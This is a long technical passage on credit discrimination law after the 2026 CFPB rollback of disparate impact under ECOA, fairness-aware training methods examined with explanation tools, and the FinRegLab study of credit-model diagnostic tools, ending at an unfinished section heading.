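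Regulation B had recognised disparate impact claims, under an "effects test", since 1977. Section 1002.6(a) now provides that this test does not apply under ECOA. The preamble to the rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), points out that the statute contains no language about effects and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The old rule relied on congressional reports from the 1970s. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that regulators and courts had accepted such claims for 50 years, and that Congress repeatedly amended the act without objecting.

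Courts have not yet settled the dispute. The National Fair Housing Alliance, represented by lawyers from Relman Colfax, has sued to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs.

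Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*), and the housing department has proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation. But these decisions do not change the statutes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so a borrower can still bring such a claim over a mortgage, though not under that act over an ordinary personal loan.

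State law fills part of the gap. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They say that disparate impact protections remain enforceable and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the details vary by state. New Jersey has adopted a disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in federal court. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

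For personal loans, these changes make proxy tests more important under federal law, because disparate treatment is the only kind of discrimination that the CFPB still recognises under ECOA. They also make a positive result harder to use, because the new commentary covers neutral criteria that function as proxies, but only if someone "designed or applied" them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people. The law firm Orrick (2026) also reads the rule as requiring discriminatory intent.

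The monitor tested whether a variable predicts race and whether its usefulness depends on race, but neither result shows what anyone intended. Intent is hardest to prove when a proxy forms inside a model during training, like the combination of A and B, because nobody designed it. A plaintiff might argue that a lender who discovered such a proxy and kept using it had "applied" it intentionally. The test would then be valuable as evidence of what the lender knew, but lenders would also have a reason not to run it. Where state law still recognises disparate impact, a plaintiff could challenge the same model without proving intent, and the outcome could still depend on what counts as an equally good alternative, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about.

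## Fairness-aware training examined with explanation methods

Upstart's monitor looked for a fairer model by trying different inputs and settings and measuring the disparity each time. A developer can also make reducing disparity one of the goals of training. Fairness-aware training does this by changing the data, the objective or the outputs. It usually improves the measure the developer chose, but that measure doesn't show what changed in the model. Using explanation methods, researchers have found some models that give weight to irrelevant traits and others that infer a person's sex without being given it.

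### Four ways to reduce a disparity

The simplest way is to make some past cases count for more than others. Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, use a scheme called reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders devised. A person in group g with outcome y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Reweighing gives each training record a weight based on its combination of group and outcome. The weight is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Suppose a lender approved 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Each approved woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 1.5, and each approved man gets 0.75, so the 30 approved women and the 60 approved men each count as 45 people. A related method, massaging, changes the recorded outcomes instead,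 relabeling some borderline rejected women as approved and some borderline approved men as rejected.

A developer can also leave the records alone and add a penalty to the training objective. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, study this version, in which scores lie between 0 and 1:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (average score of group 1 − average score of group 0)²

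A larger λ gives a smaller gap and usually a less accurate model. A constraint sets a maximum gap instead of penalizing it. The usual algorithm, exponentiated gradient reduction, fits a series of models, each correcting for the earlier models' violations of the constraint. The final classifier uses one of these models at random for each prediction, so two applicants with identical records can get different decisions.

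Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The first, the predictor, makes the decisions, and the second, the adversary, uses the predictor's output to guess the protected attribute. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, adjust the predictor at each step by moving its settings against the direction

∇L_P − (projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

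Here L_P is the predictor's error, L_A is the adversary's error, and ∇ marks the direction in which an error grows fastest. The first term makes the predictor more accurate. The second removes any part of that step that would reduce the adversary's error, and the third increases that error, with a strength set by α. The training aims at demographic parity if the adversary receives only the predictions, and at equalized odds if it also receives the true outcomes.

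The last method is to train an ordinary model and adjust its decisions afterwards, most simply by giving each group its own threshold. The methods differ in when they need the protected attribute, which matters a great deal legally.

| Method | What it changes | Protected attribute in training | Protected attribute at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing and massaging | Past records | Needed | Not needed |
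| Penalty or constraint | Training objective | Needed | Not needed |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training objective | Needed | Optional |
| Separate thresholds | Decisions | Needed to set the thresholds | Needed |

Inácio and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated loan applications from a privileged and a disadvantaged group. They created 16 scenarios by varying the size of the groups and the lender's prejudice. For models trained on all the data at once, a demographic parity constraint ranked first on fairness in all 16. An equalized odds constraint ranked first on predictive performance in 14, but it barely improved fairness. Reweighing came second on fairness in nine, although the gaps remained.

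The performance rankings are hard to interpret because in 12 of the scenarios the simulated lender raised the privileged group's scores and lowered the other group's before deciding. If a model approved a qualified applicant whom the lender had rejected because of this adjustment, the approval counted as an error and reduced the model's accuracy.

#### A change that rankings would miss

Zhang and colleagues show the effect of fair training with a small example. A coin flip r puts each person in group 0 or group 1. The model's inputs are r and a noisy measurement u, which averages one point higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression learned the score 0.7u + 0.7r. After adversarial debiasing, the score was 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The −0.6r term cancels the 0.6 points that u adds on average in group 1, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

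For a member of group 1, the interventional Shapley value of r goes from +0.35 to −0.30. The average absolute value, which auditors normally use to rank features, falls only from 0.35 to 0.30. An auditor would see almost no change in the ranking, but the reversed sign shows that the model still uses group membership, now to group 1's disadvantage.

If the law bars r as an input, the model cannot use this solution. If u is its only input, it can reach parity only by ignoring u, which makes the model useless. But if other inputs correlate with r, the model can subtract one of those instead.

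### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, designed an experiment to test this possibility. They studied disparate learning processes, their term for methods that use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model. Developers often assume that using such a model cannot result in disparate treatment, because it applies the same rule to everyone with the same record.

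The experiment used 2,000 artificial job applicants, about half of them women. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and the chance of being hired rose from about 5% at nine years to 99% at twelve. Women had 5 years of experience on average and men had 11, so the employer had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair. (In the printed formulas, the more experienced group has longer hair, but in the text and the chart, women do.) The model's inputs were experience and hair length.

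Lipton and colleagues trained one model normally and another with a method by Zafar and colleagues that reduces the correlation between sex and the predictions. The normally trained model relied on experience. The other brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by favouring applicants with long hair.

Hair length is so useful for reaching parity because it can offset the gap in experience. Women average 6 fewer years of experience than men, but their average hair length is 17.5 on the experiment's scale, compared with 7.8 for men. With that difference of 9.7 units, the average scores match if each unit of hair length counts as about 0.6 of a year of experience. Suppose the fair model adds 0.6 times hair length to years of experience and hires anyone with a total of at least 16, while the ordinary model requires 10.2 years of experience.

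| Applicant | Years of experience | Hair length | Ordinary model | Model trained towards parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired woman | 8 | 18 | Rejects | Hires |
| Short-haired woman | 12 | 4 | Hires | Rejects |
| Long-haired man | 8 | 18 | Rejects | Hires |
| Short-haired man | 12 | 4 | Hires | Rejects |

Women gain as a group because more of them have long hair. But the short-haired woman with 12 years' experience loses a job she would have got under the old, male-dominated system, and a less experienced man gains one because he has long hair. Lipton and colleagues found several people of both kinds in their test data.

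Because sex is not an input, neither its interventional Shapley value nor a counterfactual test on sex would reveal the problem here. The attribution for hair length does reveal it, particularly if the auditor compares it with the attribution in a model trained on the same data without the fairness goal. A feature that matters little without the fairness goal but a lot with it probably gained weight because it correlates with the protected attribute.

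#### Graduate admissions

Because no one would deliberately use hair length in a hiring model, Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by changing the outcomes of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The remaining inputs, such as country and research interests, were weak predictors of sex, and a classifier that used them to predict it had an AUC of 0.59.

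The method still used whatever gender information the records contained. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, mostly for applicants whose records resembled men's, though five of the 43 were women. It raised the adverse impact ratio from 0.714 to 0.776, the highest it could reach, which is still below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

Separate thresholds for men and women reached 0.783 with the same accuracy, and nearly 1.0 with less than one percentage point of accuracy lost. Lipton and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. For a given number of approvals in each group, expected accuracy is highest if the approvals go to the members with the highest p, their true chance of a good outcome. A separate threshold for each group does this. A model without access to group membership can match this accuracy only if it makes the same decisions. Otherwise it passes over some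 of these people in favour of others in their group with a lower p. The proof assumes that the developer knows p, but in practice p has to be estimated, and past prejudice may have distorted the estimates.

Thresholds also preserve the order within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less promising woman because of her hair. The developer can also ensure that no member of the disadvantaged group is worse off than before. Thresholds are the better method on these grounds, but they are also the method that Title VII most clearly forbids for employment tests.

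Hiding the attribute can also create a bad incentive. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers would benefit from adding inputs that reveal sex and predict nothing else, because these make parity easier to reach. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Lipton and Sina Fazelpour object more broadly that methods aimed only at parity ignore what caused the disparity, and that such a system may deepen the injustice it was meant to correct once people respond to its incentives.

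### Induced discrimination

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, turn this shift of weight onto correlated features into a formal definition. They start from direct discrimination, their counterpart of disparate treatment. It occurs if the law forbids the protected attribute Z to influence a decision Y, and changing Z while the other features X stay fixed nevertheless changes Y for somebody:

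E[ Y | x, z′ ] − E[ Y | x, z ] ≠ 0

Induced discrimination occurs when a new decision process replaces an old one and changes the influence of a feature associated with the protected attribute. Simply removing the attribute from the data can therefore induce discrimination.

Their running example is a set of loan interest rates. The rate should depend only on salary x₁, but biased clerks have charged

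y = β₀ − x₁ − z

where z is positive for white applicants and negative for others. A second feature, x₂, measures the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood. It has no effect on the clerks' rates, but its correlation with race is r. If a lender deletes race and trains a model on these records, the model learns

ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

For example, suppose all the variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with z equal to 1 for white applicants and −1 for an equally large group of other applicants. The base rate is 10%, and r is 0.6. The clerks charged white applicants on an average salary 9% and others 11%. After the lender deletes race, an applicant's rate depends on where they live. White applicants on an average salary now pay 9.64% on average, and others pay 10.36%. The gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.72, but the lender now charges people more for living in poor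 neighbourhoods, which is a form of redlining.

#### Measuring influence

To measure how much a feature influences decisions overall, Grabowicz and colleagues define the marginal direct effect (MDE):

MDE(z′, z) = E_X[ Y | X, z′ ] − E_X[ Y | X, z ]

The averages run over the whole population's values of X, regardless of group. The measure amounts to setting everyone's race to z′, then to z, and comparing the average outcomes, much as Lighthouse Reports did with sex in Rotterdam. Unlike older causal measures, it doesn't require the analyst to know whether race influences the other features or merely correlates with them.

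Because the MDE is an average, opposite effects can cancel out, as in the example of mothers and fathers, where the MDE of sex is zero. Grabowicz and colleagues also measured average absolute Shapley values, which avoid this problem. Their experiments led to the same conclusions with both measures, but used only logistic regressions.

#### Which methods failed

The researchers tested a range of methods on artificial data with two features, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute. In one scenario, the outcomes were discriminatory because they depended on the attribute as well as on X₁ and X₂. In another, the outcomes depended only on X₂, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute. In both scenarios, the researchers gradually raised the correlation between X₁ and the attribute from 0 to 1.

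| Method | Discriminatory outcomes | Outcomes that depend only on X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the attribute | Influence of X₁ grows with the correlation | No discrimination to pass on |
| Parity constraint | Influence of X₁ falls too far, and accuracy drops | Influence of X₁ grows although it is irrelevant |
| Reweighing; calibrated equalized odds (an output adjustment) | Influence of X₁ stays stable, but the model uses the attribute directly | Reverse discrimination, with lower accuracy |

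The result for reweighing depends on the researchers' decision to keep the protected attribute among the model's inputs, which the method doesn't require.

The parity constraint repeats the hair-length result in the last column. The paper plots the sizes without listing them, but they can be estimated roughly from the mechanism. To use X₂ without favouring either group, the model has to subtract enough of X₁ to cancel X₂'s correlation with the attribute. If that correlation is 0.5 and X₁'s is 0.8, the model has to subtract 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, of X₁ for each unit of X₂, which gives an irrelevant feature nearly two-thirds of the weight of the only relevant one.

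#### Removing one influence and keeping the rest

The remedy that Grabowicz and colleagues propose sounds paradoxical, because it begins by training a model with the protected attribute as an input. That keeps the attribute's influence separate, so it doesn't leak into correlated features. The finished model then averages the attribute out:

ŷ(x) = E_Z[ y(x, Z) ]

For each applicant, the lender runs the full model once as if the applicant were white and once as if they were not, then averages the two results, weighted by each group's share of the population. The lender therefore never needs to know the applicant's race. In the loan example this gives β₀ − x₁, so everyone on an average salary pays 10% and the neighbourhood has no effect. In the example of mothers and fathers, everyone gets a score of 0.5.

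On the artificial data, this model kept the influence of X₁ and X₂ close to the target and had a smaller disparity than a model trained without the protected attribute. The researchers also tested it on the Adult data, German credit records and COMPAS records from which they had removed 500 African Americans who did not reoffend. Most of the rival methods achieved smaller disparities on these three datasets, but they were significantly less accurate and either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one of the two features most closely correlated with it. The accuracy figures for COMPAS mean little, because the researchers measured accuracy on records they had skewed themselves.

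The method assumes that the influence of every other feature is fair. If discrimination has already lowered an applicant's salary, the lender first has to estimate a corrected salary, and Grabowicz and colleagues warn that skipping this step would leave indirect discrimination in place. The method also assumes that the data contain everything that affects both the attribute and the outcome. If groups differ in some unrecorded way that affects repayment, the full model assigns that difference to race and the averaging removes it. For the lender that Coots and colleagues studied, whose inputs did not fully capture differences in default risk, removing it would probably increase the errors for each group.

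### Using explanations during training

*LIMEOUT* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020) uses explanations from LIME to decide which features to remove from a model. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model that approximates the original model near that prediction. LimeOut adds up these explanations for a varied selection of people to produce a global ranking of features. If the top ten include sensitive features, it trains one new model for each of them, leaving that feature out, and another that leaves them all out. It then averages the predicted probabilities of all the new models.

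On the Adult data, LimeOut found that marital status, race and sex were among the ten features that contributed most. The table shows the absolute values of their contributions before and after, along with those of "relationship", a field that records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

| | Logistic regression, before | After | Random forest, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.80 | 0.48 | 1.24 | 0.31 |
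| Race | 1.93 | Outside top ten | 0.46 | Outside top ten |
| Marital status | 2.12 | Outside top ten | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Relationship | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 82.65% | 84.18% | 83.49% | 83.86% |

Removing all three sensitive features at once would have reduced accuracy to about 82% in both cases. Averaging avoids this loss because the combined model still uses the sensitive features. With three of them, LimeOut trains four models, two of which still use sex, so sex can still decide the outcome for an applicant near the threshold. If there are i sensitive features, each one remains in i − 1 of the i + 1 models. That is a third of the models with two features and four-fifths with nine. The more sensitive features the original model relied on, therefore, the less LimeOut reduces the influence of each one.

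The random forest also shows a possible case of induced discrimination. As the contribution of sex fell, that of "relationship" nearly doubled, and this feature's values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. Bhargava and colleagues describe removing correlated features as part of their method, but this one stayed in the model. They did not report approval rates for men and women, so it isn't clear whether women were better off.

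#### Interactions with the protected attribute

FairInt, from Chang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assumption-free Bias Mitigation*, targets combinations of features. It has three parts.

1. A small network guesses the protected attribute from the other inputs. Training requires the real attribute, but afterwards the guess takes its place. The guess was right for sex in 87% of the Adult records, where always guessing "male" would be right in about 67%.
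2. An attention layer, a component that assigns weights to its inputs, compares the guessed attribute with every other feature. The better a feature matches the guess, the more weight it gets in the internal representation that the model uses for its prediction.
3. Two penalties then counteract the bias. One makes the internal representations similar for the two guessed groups, and the other makes the prediction errors equally large.

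The objective adds these parts together, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting the strength of the penalties:

total loss = prediction error + λ₁ × difference in representations + λ₂ × difference in errors + error in guessing the attribute

Chang and colleagues compared FairInt with an ordinary neural network. The equalized odds gap in the table is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates.

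| Data and protected attribute | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.910 to 0.883 | 0.186 to 0.159 | 0.101 to 0.053 |
| Law school, race | 0.892 to 0.883 | 0.039 to 0.008 | 0.019 to 0.004 |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 0.922 to 0.914 | 0.036 to 0.018 | 0.055 to 0.025 |
| Diabetes, sex | 0.611 to 0.606 | 0.008 to 0.004 | 0.009 to 0.003 |

Without the penalties, the attention layer raised the parity gap on the Adult data to 0.193 and the equalized odds gap to 0.135. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer finds the biased combinations. When they added the penalties, the attention weights varied less from person to person, and the average weight between sex and "relationship" fell.

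These weights show how much of its information the layer takes from each feature, but they do not measure interactions in the sense used for Rotterdam. FairInt was not clearly the best method. On the Adult data, an older method called ARL had a parity gap of 0.111 with an AUC of 0.881, almost the same as FairInt's. Chang and colleagues left ARL out of their fairness comparison because it did worse on other datasets.

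#### Penalising the explanation

Developers can also include attributions in the training objective. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) does this for models that detect hate speech, which may learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hatred. The added term penalises the model for relying on words associated with race, gender or religion. This improved several fairness measures while largely preserving accuracy.

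A penalty of this kind could in principle train a model to produce small attributions without changing its behaviour. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research showing that developers can manipulate SHAP explanations to show no influence from a protected attribute that the model uses. The hate-speech result is more convincing than a drop in attributions alone, because the fairness measures depend on the model's decisions.

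### How much explanations change

If fairness-aware training moves weight between features, the explanations users see should change too. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with models that predict urinary infections in young children, bleeding in heart patients and reoffending in the COMPAS data. For each outcome, they trained four types of model, first normally and then with a constraint to equalize odds between Black people and everyone else. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value before and after, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

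| Model, all patients or defendants | Infections (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost (a set of decision trees) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Within racial groups, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.97, and the change sometimes differed between the two groups. In the random forest for COMPAS, for example, the correlation was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for other defendants.

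The paper describes many of these rankings as significantly different, but its test can't support that. The test checks whether a correlation is distinguishable from zero, and the paper treats every non-significant result as evidence of a difference. With only seven features, even closely matching rankings can fail a strict test. The paper therefore counts the random forest's correlation of 0.93 for infections as a significant difference, although only two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places. It counts a lower correlation of 0.76 in the bleeding data as stable, because with 210 features that is high enough to pass the test.

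The correlations are more informative. They suggest small changes for logistic regression and considerable ones for neural networks, but the most extreme case is weak evidence about fairness. The constrained network for infections detected only 1.5% of the infected children, down from 53%, so its error rates were similar for both groups mainly because it missed nearly all infections. The bleeding data are also doubtful. Only 2.3% of the patients, about 560 people, had a major bleed, but the reported scores imply that about half of the 15,959 test records were bleeding cases. The researchers must have copied or synthesised records. If they did so before setting aside the test data, that could explain why three of the four models were about 99% accurate.

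The study lacks a comparison with ordinary retraining, which can also reorder features. Because it ranks features by absolute values, its rankings would not show a reversal like the one in Zhang and colleagues' example, where the model went from favouring group 1 to penalising it.

Inácio and colleagues also examined pairs of features. After they imposed a parity constraint, influence generally spread from a few dominant features to many, but in a highly biased scenario the strongest interaction remained. They illustrate this with one randomly chosen applicant per setting, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern held generally, it would make auditing harder, because a disparity that depends on many small contributions is harder to trace than one that depends on a single feature.

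### Is it disparate treatment?

A model that never receives a person's sex may still infer it. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether fairness-aware training makes this more likely in neural networks that classify photographs of faces. The networks predicted labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", with labels such as "male" or "young" as the protected attribute. For each of 72 pairs of labels, the researchers trained networks with twelve strengths of parity penalty. They then fitted a simple probe to each network's last layer to measure how accurately it could recover the protected attribute.

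In 71 of the 72 cases, the attribute tended to become easier to recover as the penalty increased. When the network was trained to predict "attractive" at equal rates for men and women, the penalty made it separate the sexes more sharply, and the probe's accuracy for sex rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues then tested whether the decisions depended on the information about sex. They built a second network with two outputs, f for attractiveness and g for sex, and combined them as

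F = f + a₁·g + a₂

The network gives a positive decision if F is above zero. Since g is close to 0 for one sex and 1 for the other, the cut-off on f differs between men and women. The researchers then chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate a network trained with the parity penalty. The imitation agreed with that network about as well as a second network did when trained in the same way from a different random start.

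This let them run a counterfactual test on sex, in which they replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other sex and checked whether the decision changed. For the fairest networks, it changed for up to 30% of people, whereas retraining alone changed about 7% of decisions. For networks trained on massaged records, the figure reached 35%. When the penalty had reduced the disparity only slightly, as in one test on "smiling", few decisions changed and the result was inconclusive.

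The test used an imitation of the fair network, so it shows only that the network behaves as if it had separate cut-offs. Photographs are also an extreme case, since they nearly always reveal a person's sex. In Lipton and colleagues' admissions data, the model could barely predict sex, and the result was a crude preference for applicants who seemed female. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect their finding to hold for methods that remove group information from the internal representation.

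They argue from these findings that such training is probably unlawful in many US settings, including employment, education and housing. In their argument, disparate treatment can rest on an inferred attribute as well as a recorded one, so the two-output network commits it by design when it infers sex and changes the cut-off accordingly. They conclude that networks trained with a penalty or on massaged data also commit disparate treatment, because they behave in the same way and disparate treatment is judged by systematic behaviour. Lipton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the case where the other inputs fully reveal the attribute. In their view, a rule that reconstructs sex and then uses it is no less suspect than one that receives sex as an input.

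The opposing argument is that training a model is like designing a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam after seeing the results by race, but it accepted that an employer may consider fairness between races while designing an exam. A developer who uses race in training and then applies one fixed rule to every applicant could claim to have considered race only at the design stage. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that such methods fit the ruling in some sense, and note that scholars disagree about whether every formal difference in treatment is illegal.

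A model's legality depends on whether a court would judge it by its inputs or by its behaviour. The model that favours long hair is lawful if only its inputs count. If its behaviour counts, the ruling would depend on the kind of evidence that explanation methods supply, such as a feature that gained weight only because of the fairness goal. FairInt would be particularly hard to defend, since it explicitly infers each applicant's protected attribute before deciding. Grabowicz and colleagues' averaging method may be easier to defend, because it uses race in training only to remove its influence and doesn't adjust anyone's result towards a target for their group.

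Even under the broader view, a rejected applicant would have trouble proving a claim. Retraining the network changes about 7% of decisions, so Lohaus and colleagues say they cannot conclude that sex decided any particular person's outcome, only that it probably did for some of the people affected. They note that European law leaves more room for correcting indirect discrimination, and they call for US legislation that explicitly permits fair training. Until then, a US employer who wants to reduce a disparity has to choose between separate thresholds, which are accurate and easy to explain but expressly forbidden for employment tests, and methods that may have much the same effect in a form that is harder to detect.

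## Credit-model diagnostic tools: does knowing the cause of a disparity help to remove it?

Lenders have traditionally dealt with disparities one feature at a time. A compliance team identifies the inputs that contribute most to the gap between groups, drops or modifies them, and checks whether the model still predicts default well enough. This assumes that knowing what drives a disparity helps to reduce it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested this assumption on credit card models, using explanation tools that lenders can buy. Some of the tools identified the drivers well, but dropping those features did little to improve fairness and made the models less accurate. Automated searches aimed directly at minimising the disparity did better, without first identifying its cause.

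### The models and the tools

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, conducted the study with two professors at Stanford's business school. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added three free methods: SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much accuracy falls. According to FinRegLab's *Fact Sheet*, the study did not aim to identify the best tool, and the published results do not show which company gave which answer.

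The data were credit-bureau records of just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted serious delinquency on any card within two years. The records did not include race, so the team inferred it from names and addresses, much as Upstart's monitor did. The team then compared Black and Hispanic applicants, treated as one minority group, with non-Hispanic white applicants.

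The researchers built four models, and the companies built six more. The search for fairer alternatives focused on two of the researchers' models, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees.

| Model | Features | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Standardized mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
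| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the groups' average predicted risks, divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions. Zero means parity, and Blattner and colleagues consider values of around 0.2 acceptable.

The large neural network passes the four-fifths rule before any attempt to make it fairer, yet its standardized mean difference (SMD) is almost the same as the other models'. The rule uses the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which, unlike the SMD, depends on the lender's approval cut-off. The researchers set each model's cut-off so that 5% of approved applicants would be expected to default. The large network could therefore approve people with a predicted risk of up to 25%, compared with 20% for XGBoost. More lenient cut-offs generally raise the AIR, so a higher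 AIR alone may not mean that the model ranks applicants more fairly.

Blattner and colleagues judged the tools on whether they identified features that were actually related to the disparity (fidelity), whether different tools identified the same features (consistency), and whether the information helped a lender build a less discriminatory alternative (usability).

### Identifying the drivers

Each tool had to list the ten features that contributed most to the disparity in each model. Six companies did so, some in two ways, and the free methods brought the total to eleven approaches. Eight approaches combined how much the model relied on a feature with how the feature differed between the groups, and two of these used Lundberg's comparison of average SHAP values. The remaining three approaches ignored reliance. One, for example, trained a classifier to predict minority status and listed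 the classifier's ten most useful inputs, so it measured how well features could serve as proxies for minority status but not whether the credit model used them that way.

Nobody knew the true drivers of the disparity, so the researchers tested the tools' fidelity indirectly. They took a feature from a tool's list and reweighted the applicants until the feature had the same distribution in both groups. If the feature mattered, this should shrink the disparity more than doing the same with a randomly chosen feature.

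For XGBoost, equalising one listed feature raised the AIR by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Equalising the top three raised the AIR by 0.24 and lowered the SMD by 0.38, while equalising three random features raised the AIR by 0.10 and lowered the SMD by 0.22. The advantage was smaller for the logistic regression (0.18 against 0.14 for one feature), probably because a random pick from only 44 features is quite likely to matter.

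With a single feature, the SHAP-based approaches beat the random choice on the AIR 98% of the time, and the LIME and permutation approaches did so 88% of the time. The three approaches that ignored how much the model relied on each feature did so only 19% of the time. An auditor who looks for features that correlate with race, without checking whether the model uses them, will therefore often pick the wrong ones.

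In a second test, the researchers moved all ten listed features in the direction that should help minority applicants and left the rest unchanged. In the logistic regression, this lowered the average SMD from 0.57 to 0.05. In XGBoost, it lowered the SMD only to 0.51, and the AIR worsened from 0.63 to 0.51 at a stricter cut-off. The ten features make up nearly a quarter of the logistic regression's inputs but less than 2% of XGBoost's.

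### How far the tools agreed

The table shows how many of the ten listed features an average pair of approaches had in common.

| Approaches compared | Logistic regression and small network | XGBoost and large network |
|---|---|---|
| The three with the highest fidelity | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| The six based on SHAP | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| The three that ignored reliance | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Blattner and colleagues emphasise the top row and conclude that good tools largely agree. The middle row is less encouraging, because a lender that applied two SHAP-based tools to the same complex model would typically get lists with only two features in common. Without a fidelity test, the lender would not know which list to trust.

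Some of the disagreement is superficial. A credit file may record payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features, so two tools can pick different features that both reflect late payment. When the researchers grouped features by the kind of information they contain, the SHAP-based approaches agreed on 3.6 items out of ten for the complex models. Grouping by loan product raised the figure to 7.2, but that scheme had only four categories, so a large overlap was almost inevitable.

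The lists also depended on the model. The same tool's lists for XGBoost and the large neural network shared an average of 3.6 features, although both models were trained on the same data and were about equally accurate. A list of drivers therefore describes one particular model, and a lender that retrains its model may need a new list.

### Removing the disparity

Five companies and the research team then proposed less discriminatory alternatives. Two companies recommended dropping the features most closely related to the disparity, and one recommended giving some training records more weight than others. The remaining three proposals were automated searches:

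- The research team added the SMD to the training objective as a penalty and varied its strength.
- One company combined such a penalty with adversarial debiasing.
- Another tried many combinations of features and settings without using minority status, leaving a separate team to measure the disparity afterwards.

Each search produced a range of models, so a lender could choose how much accuracy to give up. The table gives the results for XGBoost.

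| Remedy | Disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping features | Smaller in the better case, no improvement in the worse | Large loss in the better case, some loss in the worse |
| Reweighting records | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Automated search | AIR up by about 0.10 | AUC down by about 0.025 |

The paper plots the SMD results without listing the values. No search did best on every measure, probably because each optimised a different one.

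The automated searches also lowered accuracy, but they did reduce the disparity. Before the searches, XGBoost and the two companies' replicas of it approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants at a 20% cut-off, a ratio of 0.72. The fairest models from the searches raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and the white approval rate by 2, 0 and 8 points respectively, which implies ratios of about 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88.

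Not everyone who gains approval benefits, since the models' approval rate for minority applicants who later defaulted rose by 7, 8 and 16 percentage points. The paper's figures for wrongful rejections are unreliable, because they include a fall of 24 points from a starting rate of 10%.

Dropping features did help in two cases. In the logistic regression, it sometimes improved both accuracy and fairness. But the companies had recommended dropping so many of the 44 features that the researchers used an automatic procedure to choose replacements from the full set, so the remedy did not come entirely from the companies' recommendations. In one company's own model, dropping features raised the AIR substantially with a small loss of accuracy. The SMD did not improve comparably, so the gain may have depended on the cut-off.

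The result may also be weak evidence about reweighting in general. The company supplied only four different weights, and Blattner and colleagues suspect that a more detailed scheme would have had more effect. Reweighing did reduce disparities in Inácio and colleagues' simulations.

### Why dropping a driver fails

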